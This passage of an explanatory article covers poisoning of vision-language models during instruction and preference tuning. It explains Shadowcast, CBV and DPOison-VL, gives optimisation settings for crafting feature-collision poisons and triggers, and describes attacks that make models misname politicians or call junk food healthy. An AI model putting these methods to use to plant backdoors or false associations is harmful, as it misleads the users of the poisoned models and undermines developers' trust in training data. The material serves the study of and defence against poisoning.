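# Poisoning visual instruction tuning of vision-language models

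## How vision-language models are instruction-tuned, and where poison enters

A vision-language model (VLM), which many papers call a multimodal large language model (MLLM), takes an image and text as input and answers in text. A user can ask it what a photograph shows, how to read a chart, or what a dashboard warning light means. Developers usually build a VLM by combining an existing image network with an existing language network, then fine-tuning the combination on examples that pair an image with an instruction and the desired response. This fine-tuning is called visual instruction tuning. In a data poisoning attack, someone adds or alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker intends. Attackers have an opportunity to do this because developers gather much of their data by crowdsourcing and web crawling, as Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) note in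 *Shadowcast*.

### From image and question to answer

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5, which is a good model to learn on because it is about as simple as a VLM gets and is used in many poisoning experiments. It has three parts. The vision encoder is a CLIP network, already trained on images and their captions to turn pictures into numbers. The connector is a small two-layer network. The language model is Vicuna, with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

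Suppose a user submits a photograph of people loading luggage into a black car and asks what type of vehicle it is.

1. The encoder receives the picture at 336 × 336 pixels and divides it into squares 14 pixels wide, which makes 24 × 24 = 576 of them. For each square it outputs a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes what is there.
2. The connector maps each feature vector into the space in which the language model represents words.
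3. The language model reads the mapped vectors and the words of the question as one sequence, and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The language model receives an image's features, not its pixels. Two images with the same features therefore get the same answer, however different they look to a person. The stealthiest poisoning attacks exploit this by altering one image until its features match those of another, a technique called feature collision.

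### A training example and its loss

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) describe how they had a text-only version of GPT-4 write the instruction-tuning examples for the first LLaVA model. For a photograph of people with luggage and a black sport utility vehicle, GPT-4 received five captions and the coordinates of boxes around the people and bags, but not the image. One resulting example consists of the photograph, an instruction asking what type of vehicle it features, and a response identifying a black sport utility vehicle. Another asks what challenges the people face, and the response explains that they have a lot of luggage to fit into the vehicle. The full set held 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning examples.

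Write $I$ for the image, $x$ for the instruction and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the tokens of the response. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the response, given the image and the instruction:

$$\ell(I, x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x, I)$$

Each term measures how little probability the model gave to the correct next token. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the term is about 0.1. If it gave 0.01, the term is about 4.6, and training adjusts the weights much more strongly. Only response tokens count towards the sum. The model conditions on the image and the instruction but isn't trained to predict them. Current models still work this way. For example, *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes masking the image tokens out of the loss.

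Poison enters through the training examples because the formula has no term for truth. "Correct" in the last paragraph means only "present in the training example". If an example shows a lime and the response calls it a lemon, training raises the probability of "lemon" for pictures with those features, in the same way that it teaches the model everything else.

### Which parts learn

Training need not change all three parts. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the connector on captioned images, so that it would map image features to meaningful points in the word space. In the second, they kept the encoder frozen and trained the connector and the language model on instruction examples. LLaVA-1.5 uses the same two stages, with 558,000 image-text pairs in the first and 665,000 instruction examples in the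 second.

Other open models made other choices. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, compare the training of several:

| Model | Vision encoder | Parts that instruction tuning updates |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | CLIP | connector, language model |
| InternVL2-8B (2024) | InternViT | encoder, connector, language model |
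| Cambrian-8B (2024) | several encoders side by side | connector, language model |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B (2024) | encoder read through cross-attention layers | vision pathway only |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (2025) | RICE-ViT | encoder, connector, language model |

Developers differ on whether to freeze the vision encoder during visual instruction tuning. Xu and colleagues (2024) described a frozen encoder as typical, while Shapourian and colleagues (2026) describe the usual recipe as aligning the connector first and then updating everything. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes unfreezing all three parts after a first phase on the connector, while the Gemma team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the encoders frozen in the models that have them. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) calls the published comparisons of freezing and training mixed. The choice seems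 to affect accuracy little. With staged training in *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), training the encoder throughout instead of freezing it changed the average over six benchmarks from 61.9% to 62.5% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 68.6% to 68.4% in Qwen3-VL-8B. Developers therefore have no strong reason to prefer one approach, and an attacker may encounter either.

Whether the victim freezes the vision encoder matters a good deal to an attacker who crafts images by their features. If the victim uses a public encoder and leaves it frozen, the attacker can download the same encoder and compute exactly the features that training will use. If the victim trains the encoder, its features drift away from those of the attacker's copy, and a crafted image may no longer match its target as well. How much worse the match becomes is an empirical question, and presumably depends on how much the encoder changes.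 But the choice of which parts to freeze does little against backdoors. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, found that fine-tuning almost any major component can implant one.

Current open models also differ from LLaVA-1.5 in how they feed images to the language model. Qwen3-VL takes features from three levels of its encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, so an attacker who matches only the encoder's final output matches only part of what the language model receives. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no encoder. It maps patches of 48 × 48 pixels straight into the language model's input space using a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026) counts this model and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling as the first large open-weight models to handle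 text, audio and images this way. An attacker who wanted to match features in such a model would have to look for them inside the language model.

Learning during fine-tuning is fairly well localised within the language model. When Palacios and colleagues fine-tuned only layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model kept 98.9% of the performance of full fine-tuning; training only the remaining layers kept 93.7%. They used clean data, so their experiment does not test whether a poisoned association between image and word would form in the same middle layers, though that seems plausible.

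### A poisoned dataset in miniature

In a hypothetical case, a grocer tunes a VLM for use at the checkout on 1,000 photographs of fruit, each paired with an instruction to name the fruit and a one-line response. An attacker has replaced 20 of these examples.

The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If the attacker had instead added 20 examples to the 1,000, the rate would be 20 in 1,020, or 1.96%. Dividing by only the clean examples would give 2%. The difference is negligible here, but with 500 added examples the two methods give 33% and 50%, so it helps to check which total a paper divides by.

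A poisoning rate alone also doesn't show how many examples were poisoned. Xu and colleagues report attacks that work with as few as 50 poisoned examples alongside 3,500 clean ones, a rate of 1.4%. The same 50 would make up 0.0075% of LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 instruction examples, and about 0.0002% of the 22 million that LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 uses. The small experiment doesn't show whether 50 would still be enough in those larger sets.

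Suppose an attacker wants the model to identify limes as lemons. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker submits 20 photographs of limes with the response "This is a lemon." Anyone who looks through the data can see that the image and text disagree. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker submits 20 photographs of lemons, correctly described as lemons, after slightly changing the pixels so that the encoder's features resemble those of limes. A reviewer sees nothing wrong, but during training the language model receives lime-like features together with the word "lemon", much as it would in dirty-label poisoning.

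Either way, the poisoned model misidentifies unaltered images. When the grocer's customers put limes on the counter, the model calls them lemons. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of new, unaltered lime photographs that the model calls lemons. If it does so for 150 out of 200, the ASR is 75%. This rate should be compared with that of a model trained on clean data. If the clean model calls 10 of the same 200 limes lemons, the poison accounts for 70 percentage points.

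A different attacker, who wants free fruit, might paste a small blue square into the corner of 20 assorted training photographs and change each response to "This item is free." The square is a trigger, and the behaviour it activates is a backdoor. Without the square, the model names fruit as well as before. Published triggers include patches, patterns, phrases and physical objects. Evaluating a backdoor requires measuring the attack success rate (ASR) both with and without the trigger. If 190 of 200 test photographs with the square produce the false response, the ASR with the trigger is 95%. The ASR on the same photographs without the square should be close to zero, because a model that called fruit free for every customer would soon be withdrawn. *BackdoorVLM* reports both rates, along with the model's scores on ordinary captioning and question answering. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning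 Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls such scores on ordinary tasks clean performance.

The two families differ in whom they harm and who might notice them. A poison that acts on ordinary images affects every user who shows the model a lime, even if they do nothing unusual. Xu and colleagues argue that this makes it worse than a jailbreak, which requires the user to supply a malicious prompt. But the grocer can also find this poison with a plain accuracy test, if the test includes enough limes. The same test will miss the backdoor, because the test photographs don't contain the trigger square. The attacker is usually the one who shows the model the trigger, although a user could set off the behaviour by accident if the trigger is an everyday object.

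The literature uses these terms more loosely. Fendley and colleagues use "trigger" for any modification of the training data, and "identity trigger" for cases where the attacker changes nothing at test time. *BackdoorVLM* lists Shadowcast, Xu and colleagues' attack, among backdoor attacks, although it works on unaltered photographs. It is clearer to keep "backdoor" for attacks that need a trigger when the model is in use.

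### What the attacker controls and what the attacker can see

Both attackers above could only contribute examples. They are data-level attackers: the grocer chose the model, the loss and the training schedule. A training-level attacker controls the loss or the training run as well, and hands over a finished model. Fendley and colleagues call the two cases data poisoning and model poisoning. One formula, adapted from *BackdoorVLM*, covers both:

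$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(I, x, y) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{\text{poisoned}} \ell_b(I, x, y)$$

For a data-level attacker, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\ell_b$ is the same loss $\ell$ used for the clean examples. (*BackdoorVLM* writes the two terms as averages, but $\lambda = 1$ describes ordinary training on the mixed data only if they are sums.) Each of the grocer's 20 poisoned examples then has the same weight as each of the 980 clean ones. A training-level attacker could set $\lambda$ to 49 to give both groups the same total weight, or design an $\ell_b$ that implants the behaviour while protecting ordinary performance. TrojVLM and VLOOD, two published training-level attacks, use such tailored losses. A high success rate from a training-level attack is relevant to the risk of downloading a model from a stranger, but it is little evidence of what an outsider with 20 photographs could do.

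Attackers also differ in what they know about the target. In the grey-box setting of Xu and colleagues, the attacker has access only to the target's vision encoder. This is a fairly weak assumption, because many open models use public encoders. In the black-box setting, the attacker has no access to the target and crafts the images on a surrogate, another open VLM, hoping they will also work on the target. Xu and colleagues used InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 as surrogates and tested the poison on LLaVA-1.5. The distinction matters for images and triggers that the attacker optimises against a network. It hardly matters for an attacker who pastes a blue square into a photograph, because pasting requires no encoder.

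Even an attacker who controls only training data may know more in an experiment than in practice. Fendley and colleagues note that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which lets the researchers check in advance that the attack works on it.

### Where these attacks came from

Most of the ideas are older than VLMs. Fendley and colleagues trace the poisoning of deep neural networks to BadNets (2017), in which Gu and colleagues digitally placed stickers on stop signs in the training images so that a classifier would misread signs bearing the sticker. Shafahi and colleagues introduced clean-label poisoning of image classifiers in 2018, and Xu and colleagues craft their images with a method derived from it. In 2022 Carlini and Terzis poisoned contrastive image-text training, the method behind CLIP, in which a network learns to give an image and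 its caption similar vectors. Their poisons were dirty-label, pairing images with captions that did not fit. Many attacks on VLMs that write free text, including Shadowcast, appeared from 2024 onward. *BackdoorVLM* lists ten, six by data-level attackers and four by training-level attackers. Their threat models differ so much that their success rates are hard to compare.

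## How imperceptible image changes make a correct-looking example harmful

Attackers usually make clean-label poisons by feature collision. In the grocer's dataset, for example, the attacker adjusts the pixels of the correctly captioned lemon photograph, within a tight limit, until the vision encoder outputs nearly the same features for it as for a photograph of a lime.

### Matching the features of another image

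Xu and colleagues call the thing users will photograph the original concept, and the thing the attacker wants the model to see instead the destination concept. Here limes are the original concept and lemons the destination. Their attack, Shadowcast, takes one image of each and solves

$$\min_{x_p} \; \lVert F(x_p) - F(x_o) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_p - x_d \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

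In this formula $x$ stands for an image, not an instruction:

- $x_d$ is the lemon photograph and $x_o$ the lime photograph.
- $x_p$ is the poisoned image that the attacker is looking for.
- $F$ is the vision encoder, so $F(x_p)$ is the list of features it outputs for the poisoned image.
- $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of numbers.
- $\lVert \cdot \rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference in any single pixel value.
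- $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel value may change.

The attacker solves this by projected gradient descent, which starts from the lemon photograph and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the features of the current image and their distance from the lime's features.
2. Work backwards through the encoder to find, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would shorten that distance.
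3. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that helps.
4. Return any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the lemon photograph to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.

Xu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8/255. On the 0 to 255 pixel scale, a value of 100 in the lemon photograph can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. They ran 2,000 steps, moving values by 0.2 levels per step for the first 1,000 and by 0.1 after that. A value can reach the edge of its allowed range in 40 steps, so most of the run is spent searching for the combination of changes that brings the features closest. One image took 86 seconds on average with LLaVA-1.5's encoder on an NVIDIA A4000, a workstation graphics card, so 50 poisoned images would take about 72 minutes.

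Xu and colleagues created the text for each poisoned image by having LLaVA-1.5 caption the unaltered destination image, then having GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrase the caption to emphasize the destination concept. Without the paraphrase, a caption of a nutritious meal may list the food but not mention health, and the model would learn little about health from the example.

Feature collision comes from work on image classifiers. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, minimised the sum of two terms, the squared distance between features and a penalty on visible change:

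$$\lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert_2^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert_2^2$$

Here $t$ is the target image, $b$ is the base image that the poison should look like, and $\beta$ sets how heavily visible change counts. Shadowcast replaces the penalty with a hard limit on how much each pixel can change. The larger difference is in the goal. Shafahi and colleagues wanted a classifier to mislabel one particular image, which they already had when crafting the poison. Xu and colleagues want the model to misread every new picture of the original concept, so matching the features of one lime image isn't enough. They pair images at random from two collections of about 200, which spreads the poisons over the part of feature space where limes lie, so a customer's lime will probably fall near some of them.

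### Why such small changes are enough

A change of 8 levels in 255 is hard to see, but it is enough to make a model mistake a lemon for a lime because an image has so many pixel values and the attacker can adjust all of them at once. LLaVA-1.5 reads 336 × 336 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 338,688 values.

Take a made-up feature that is a plain weighted sum of the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, where every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. Changing one value by 8/255, about 0.031, moves the feature by 0.000031, which is nothing. But the attacker knows the weights. If every value with a positive weight goes up by 0.031 and every value with a negative weight goes down by 0.031, all the small effects have the same sign, and the feature moves by

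$$338{,}688 \times 0.001 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 10.6$$

Random noise of the same strength would push some terms up and others down. They mostly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of pixel values:

$$\sqrt{338{,}688} \times 0.001 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.018$$

The aligned perturbation has 582 times the effect of the random one, though both are equally faint to the eye. This is why a calculated perturbation can make a model misidentify a lemon as a lime when camera noise doesn't.

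A real encoder is harder to steer than this sum because it isn't linear and the attacker has to move all its features with the same pixels. LLaVA-1.5's encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or about 590,000 values, which is more than the number of pixel values the attacker can adjust. The attacker therefore can't expect a perfect match within the budget and uses the closest one the optimiser finds.

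### When features match exactly, and when they match partly

Suppose the match were perfect, so that $F(x_p) = F(x_o)$. The connector and the language model receive only the features, so they would compute the same probabilities for both images, whatever their weights. The loss on the poisoned lemon photograph with the caption "This is a lemon" would then equal the loss on the lime photograph with the same caption, and training on either pair would change the weights in the same way.

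With a partial match the lesson gets weaker, and a simplified model shows by how much. Let the model's score for the word "lemon" be a weighted sum of features, $w \cdot F(x)$. A training step on the poisoned example adds a small multiple of that example's features to the weights, so $w$ becomes $w + c\,F(x_p)$. The score that a lime photograph gets for "lemon" then rises by

$$c \, F(x_p) \cdot F(x_o)$$

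If the two feature vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 1, the lime gets the full effect. At a similarity of 0.7 it gets 70% of it, and at 0 it gets none. An attacker with a mediocre match can partly compensate by adding more poisoned examples, although correctly labelled limes in the training set counteract them. A language model is far from linear, but the predicted gradual decline fits what Xu and colleagues found. When they crafted images on one VLM and attacked another, the attack grew weaker but didn't generally fail. Feature collision has been less reliable against classifiers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning, describes it as brittle when the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture and training settings.

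The same reasoning can also be used to protect private photographs. *DP^2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) aims to stop strangers from fine-tuning a VLM on someone's photographs so that it names the person and their relatives. It perturbs each photograph to push its features, measured after the connector, away from their clean values and towards the opposite direction. A VLM trained on the protected photographs learns to link the name to features that ordinary pictures of the person don't have. Miao and colleagues report that this works across several VLMs, but that perturbing images individually, without a common shift, gives too little protection because fine-tuning overcomes it.

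### When the encoder trains too

The argument so far assumes a frozen encoder. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) relies on the same condition for text-to-image generators. Many of the reward models that score generated images process them with frozen encoders, and the paper's attack uses feature collision against those encoders.

Training can reduce the loss on a poisoned example by associating the word "lemon" with lime-like features, as the attacker hopes. If the developer also trains the encoder, training can instead change the encoder until the poisoned photograph has lemon features again, which doesn't affect how the model describes limes.

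Shafahi and colleagues observed both outcomes in classifiers. They first retrained only the last layer of InceptionV3, a pretrained image network, to tell dogs from fish. A single poisoned image among 1,801 training examples made the classifier mislabel its target in all 1,099 trials, with a median confidence of 99.6%, while accuracy on other images fell by 0.2% on average. The poison rotated the classifier's decision boundary by 23 degrees. They acknowledge that this was an easy case, because the layer had more trainable weights (2,048) than training examples and could therefore fit every example.

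Shafahi and colleagues then trained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled photographs, starting from pretrained weights. The target was an aeroplane and the poison looked like a frog. Before training, the features of the two overlapped as planned. Training changed the early layers until the poison's features lay among those of the frogs again, and the decision boundary hardly moved. To make the attack work, they had to use about 50 poisons and blend a faint copy of the target into each one, a method they call watermarking. The success rate then reached up to 60%. Feature collision fails against networks that start from random weights. In *MetaPoison* (2020), its success rate against them was 0% at every budget, because there were no features to collide with when the attacker made the images.

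Nobody seems to have published the corresponding experiment on a VLM, with feature-collision poisons and an encoder that trains. A VLM's encoder starts from extensive pretraining, and instruction tuning often passes over the data only once, so each poisoned image has few chances to change the encoder. The result might therefore fall between those for the classifier with a frozen extractor and the one whose layers all trained, but this is a guess. Training the encoder would protect only against attacks that depend on fixed features. *MetaPoison* introduces an attack that chooses pixels for their effect on training itself, and it worked on networks trained from scratch. With 1% of the data poisoned, these networks labelled the target birds as dogs more than half the time.

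### Building trigger features into a natural-looking image

Shadowcast acts on ordinary photographs, whereas *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses correct-looking images to plant a backdoor. The standard goal is to make a VLM describe people as dogs whenever a trigger is present, while changing only the images in the training examples and none of the text.

The trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that the attacker can add to any image. Guo and colleagues compute it on CLIP by searching for the pattern that most reduces the similarity between images and their correct captions. They choose it because a model can easily learn a pattern that shifts CLIP's features strongly and consistently. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack's success rate on captioning was 84% with this trigger, 78% with a patch and 74% with plain noise.

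To put the features of the trigger into a training image, CBV uses a diffusion model, in this case Stable Diffusion 1.4. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step it estimates the score, the direction in which the noisy image would become more like a real one. CBV adds two terms to the score:

$$s' = s + \lambda_I \nabla S_I + \lambda_T \nabla S_T$$

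$S_I$ is the CLIP similarity between the image being generated and an image that contains the trigger. $S_T$ is the similarity between the generated image and the text that describes the triggered image. The weights $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_T$ control how strongly each term influences the result. The process starts from a noised copy of the clean photograph, so the result keeps much of the photograph's content while its features move towards those of the triggered image. Without the text term, the success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 86% to 74%.

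CBV also changes only the regions of the image that matter most for recognising the subject, which it finds using a heatmap from a separate classifier, and keeps the original pixels everywhere else. An unaltered caption can teach a model to say "dog" only if it already mentions a dog, so the poisoned images are presumably dog pictures that take on the features of triggered pictures of people. This would match the lemon and lime arrangement, with a triggered person in place of the lime.

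Guo and colleagues used a 5% poison rate and tested four VLMs on captioning (MSCOCO) and question answering (VQA v2). The last column gives each model's accuracy on ordinary questions after clean and after poisoned training.

| Model | ASR, captioning | ASR, question answering | Accuracy, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.8% | 84.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.8% | 85.9% | 77.1% → 75.0% |
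| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.1% | 83.6% | 80.3% → 79.4% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 87.7% | 85.6% | 79.8% → 76.9% |

Four dirty-label backdoors scored 88% to 95% in the same tests, so keeping the text intact lowered the attacker's success rate only a little. Five clean-label attacks designed for image or video classifiers scored only 5% to 15%. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the richer content that a VLM needs from an image, because matching a class is not enough when the output is a sentence. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, success rose from about 60% at a poison rate of 2% to close to 80% at 4%. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of ordinary performance as close to none, which is fair for Qwen2.5-VL but understates the loss for LLaVA-1.5, where accuracy dropped by more than three points.

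The attacker in these experiments used only CLIP, never the victim model. LLaVA-1.5 has a CLIP encoder, so the attacker knew more about that model than "black-box" implies. The attack scored similarly on the other three models, which suggests that it doesn't depend on that advantage. CBV is also fast, and Guo and colleagues timed it at 29 seconds per image.

### Poisoning preferences through the gradient

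Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attack a later stage of training. After instruction tuning, many developers apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which each example has an image, a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. Write $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

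where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when training raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

In one attack, the poisoned example is a photograph of Joe Biden paired with a question about who he is. The chosen response names Biden and the rejected one names Donald Trump. This preference is correct, so a reviewer has no reason to object. Yet after training on enough such examples, the model calls Trump "Joe Biden".

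Jian and Yang don't try to match features. They ask what a training step on the poisoned example does to the model's weights, and they choose the pixels accordingly. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the margin by which the model prefers the correct answer to the attacker's answer on ordinary photographs of Trump. The attacker wants $\mathcal{T}$ to fall below zero. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes it by approximately

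$$-\eta \, \langle g_t, \; g_c + g_p \rangle$$

$g_t$ is the gradient of $\mathcal{T}$, the direction in weight space that increases it fastest, while $g_c$ and $g_p$ are the gradients of the DPO loss on the clean and the poisoned examples. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The attacker can influence only $g_p$, and only through the pixels, so DPOison-VL adjusts them by projected gradient descent ($\epsilon$ = 8/255, 200 steps) to align $g_p$ with $g_t$. Each step of ordinary DPO training on the poisoned examples then reduces the margin. The attacker ranks the candidates by how much each should reduce the margin and submits the best.

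Shadowcast needs a copy of the encoder, but DPOison-VL needs the weights of the entire model just before DPO. An attacker could realistically have these weights when the developer starts from a public checkpoint.

Jian and Yang tested three substitutions on Qwen3-VL-2B, with 12,283 clean preference pairs. Their poison rate is a percentage of the clean pairs, so 2% means about 246 poisoned pairs and 5% means about 614. Several pairs may use the same image. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer on new, unaltered images.

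| Training data | Trump → Biden (2%) | Red car → blue (5%) | Red traffic light → green (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs only | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random noise on the images | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| DPOison-VL | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Openly swapped preferences | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

Random noise of the same strength had no effect, as expected from the cancelling terms. DPOison-VL was almost as effective as openly swapping the preferences on two tasks and slightly more effective on the red car task, although none of its annotations were wrong. The models still answered correctly on 86% to 98% of ordinary pictures of Biden, blue cars and green lights. Jian and Yang also taught models to call junk food healthy. At a 2% poisoning rate, this succeeded on 97% of test images with Qwen3-VL-2B and 87% with Qwen3-VL-8B, but only 49% with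 InternVL3.5-8B. Raising the rate to 5% increased InternVL3.5-8B's figure to 74%.

Feature collision's poor results count against the argument that matching features transfer what the model learns from one image to another. If the features matched perfectly, teaching the model to prefer "Biden" for a Biden photograph would also teach it to prefer "Biden" for Trump's features, and the attack should work. Jian and Yang think that responses in preference data differ in finer ways than class labels do. But the match was probably far from perfect, because Qwen3-VL's language model receives features from several levels of the encoder. The experiment also differs from Shadowcast's in its loss function and training data. It shows that feature collision can't be relied on with a current model and a different training stage, but it doesn't show which of these changes caused the poor results.

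### What counts as clean-label, and what people can see

Xu and colleagues call Shadowcast a clean-label attack because each image appears to a person to match its text. Guo and colleagues classify it as a dirty-label attack because the attacker writes the text. Under their definition, a clean-label attacker starts with an existing image-text pair and may change only the image.

Both can appeal to Shafahi and colleagues, who introduced the term "clean-label" for attacks in which the poisons look correctly labelled to an expert and the attacker doesn't control the labelling. For a classifier, a poison that looks correctly labelled doesn't require control of the labelling, since an honest annotator who sees a frog will write "frog". For a VLM, a poison can look correctly labelled even if the attacker chose its text, because many different texts correctly describe the same picture. For example,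 "a bowl of salad" and a paragraph praising the salad's vitamins can both accurately describe the same photograph. Shadowcast's attempts to present junk food as healthy depend on texts like the paragraph.

DPOison-VL falls between the two definitions. Jian and Yang stress that they perturb only images, but their attacker also contributes the preference pairs, sampling responses from the initial model and then filtering them. Asking what a developer does with the data is more useful than choosing between the definitions. If reviewers only check that text and image agree, Shadowcast passes, and "clean-label" is a reasonable name for it. If the developer discards contributed texts and has annotators write new ones, Shadowcast's identity swap might survive, since annotators would still name Biden, but the praise of vitamins would be gone. An attack that works with whatever honest text an image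 already has, as Guo and colleagues claim for CBV, is stronger in this respect. Jian and Yang's label "image-only" describes that property better than "clean-label".

Guo and colleagues also dispute that bounded perturbations are invisible. They say that images made by earlier methods have perceptible noisy spots in the background, and they print examples, including one from Shadowcast. This is plausible, because the limit $\epsilon$ is the same for every pixel, and a shift of a few levels that disappears in grass or hair has no texture to hide it in a clear sky or on a painted wall. To avoid this, CBV leaves most of the background untouched and lets the diffusion model change the subject freely, as long as the result looks natural.

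Their comparison is not a fair test of Shadowcast as published, because they ran the earlier methods with a "perturbation rate" of 0.1 and 300 steps. If that rate limits pixel change, each pixel can shift by about 25 levels instead of 8, which would make any noise much easier to see. Their low success rates for Shadowcast, 56% to 66%, come from the same altered settings and a different task.

None of the three papers reports asking people to pick out poisoned images. Xu and colleagues recruited human evaluators, but to rate the poisoned models' answers. Jian and Yang had the AI model GPT-6-luna judge whether the perturbed images kept their meaning, and they also computed similarity scores. On the SSIM scale, where 1 means identical, their images score 0.87 to 0.90 against the originals, and CBV's images score 0.71. By this measure CBV changes its images more, which is consistent with its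 aim of making them look natural to a reviewer who has never seen the originals and so cannot compare.

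## Making an assistant misidentify people and argue for false claims

An attacker who has matched an image's features to those of something else still needs text for the model to associate with those features. For an image classifier, this text is a single class label. A VLM answers in sentences, so the attacker can do more than make it misname things. Xu and colleagues describe two kinds of attack. In a label attack, the poisoned model mistakes one thing for another, such as Donald Trump for Joe Biden. In a persuasion attack, it argues for a false claim, such as that a hamburger is healthy because it is rich in vitamins. Both attacks work without a trigger, when the user shows the model an ordinary photograph and asks an ordinary question.

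### Writing the text half of a poison

The text has to fit the image, or a reviewer will notice the mismatch. It also has to state the destination concept plainly, because training only raises the probability of words that appear in the response.

If the text for a photograph of a salad calls the food healthy and gives reasons, many of its tokens express the attacker's message, and each of those tokens adds a term to the loss.

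Xu and colleagues have GPT-3.5-turbo rewrite LLaVA-1.5's caption of the unaltered image, with instructions that depend on the task. For the label attacks, they tell it only to mention "Joe Biden" or "low fuel light". For food, they tell it to call the food healthy, explain why, and mention protein, vitamins, fibre and the like where appropriate. For pictures of children playing sport, they tell it to say that the activity is good for the children's physical health and, where appropriate, that the children are focused and having a great time.

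One finished text describes a bowl of avocados, tomatoes and zucchini on a wooden table, calls the meal healthy, and says the vegetables provide fibre, vitamins and amino acids. A fact-checker would find little to object to. The rewriting doesn't always produce natural prose. For example, the text for a picture of Biden in military uniform, holding a sword, names him as the current president and compares his looks with Napoleon's. A reviewer who checks only whether text and image agree would still accept both texts.

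### Four tasks and a small training set

Xu and colleagues tested Shadowcast on two label attacks and two persuasion attacks.

| What the user photographs | What the attacker wants the model to see | Test question | Kind of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Who is this person? | Label |
| Check engine light | Low fuel light | What does this warning light mean? | Label |
| Junk food | Healthy and nutritious food | Is the food in the image healthy? | Persuasion |
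| Children playing video games | Activities good for physical health | Is this activity good for physical health? | Persuasion |

They collected more than 500 pictures per concept from Google's image search and removed poor or irrelevant ones by hand. About 200 pictures of each concept were used to make the poisons, and another 200 of each original concept served as the test set. The search terms show that the "junk food" task is narrower than its name suggests. It covers only hamburgers, with or without fries, so the experiment doesn't show whether the poisoned model would also recommend doughnuts. The video game pictures came from searches such as "kids screen" and "child digital device", which could return a child holding almost any gadget.

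The victim model was the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Xu and colleagues froze its vision encoder and trained the language model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added weights. The clean data were cc-sbu-align, a set of 3,500 images with detailed descriptions that had been used to tune an earlier VLM, MiniGPT-4. For each task, they made 200 to 300 poisons and mixed a random 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 100, 150 or 200 of them into the clean data. They calculate the poison rate as the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples alone, so 50 poisons is a rate of 1.4% and 200 is 5.7%.

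Training passed over the data once, in batches of 128, so the model was trained on each poisoned example only once. With 30 poisoned examples, training took about 28 weight updates, and an average batch contained one poisoned example and 127 clean ones.

The clean data probably did little to counteract the poisoned examples, since they are general descriptions of general pictures, and presumably few of them name Trump or evaluate a hamburger. If the training set had many correctly named photographs of Trump, each one would weaken the false association, and the attacker would need more poisoned examples. Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the 3,500 clean examples are relevant to their four tasks.

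### Wrong names and wrong warning lights

A label attack succeeds on a test photograph if the answer names the destination concept and not the original one. A vague answer, such as "a man in a suit", counts as a failure, and so does an answer that names both concepts.

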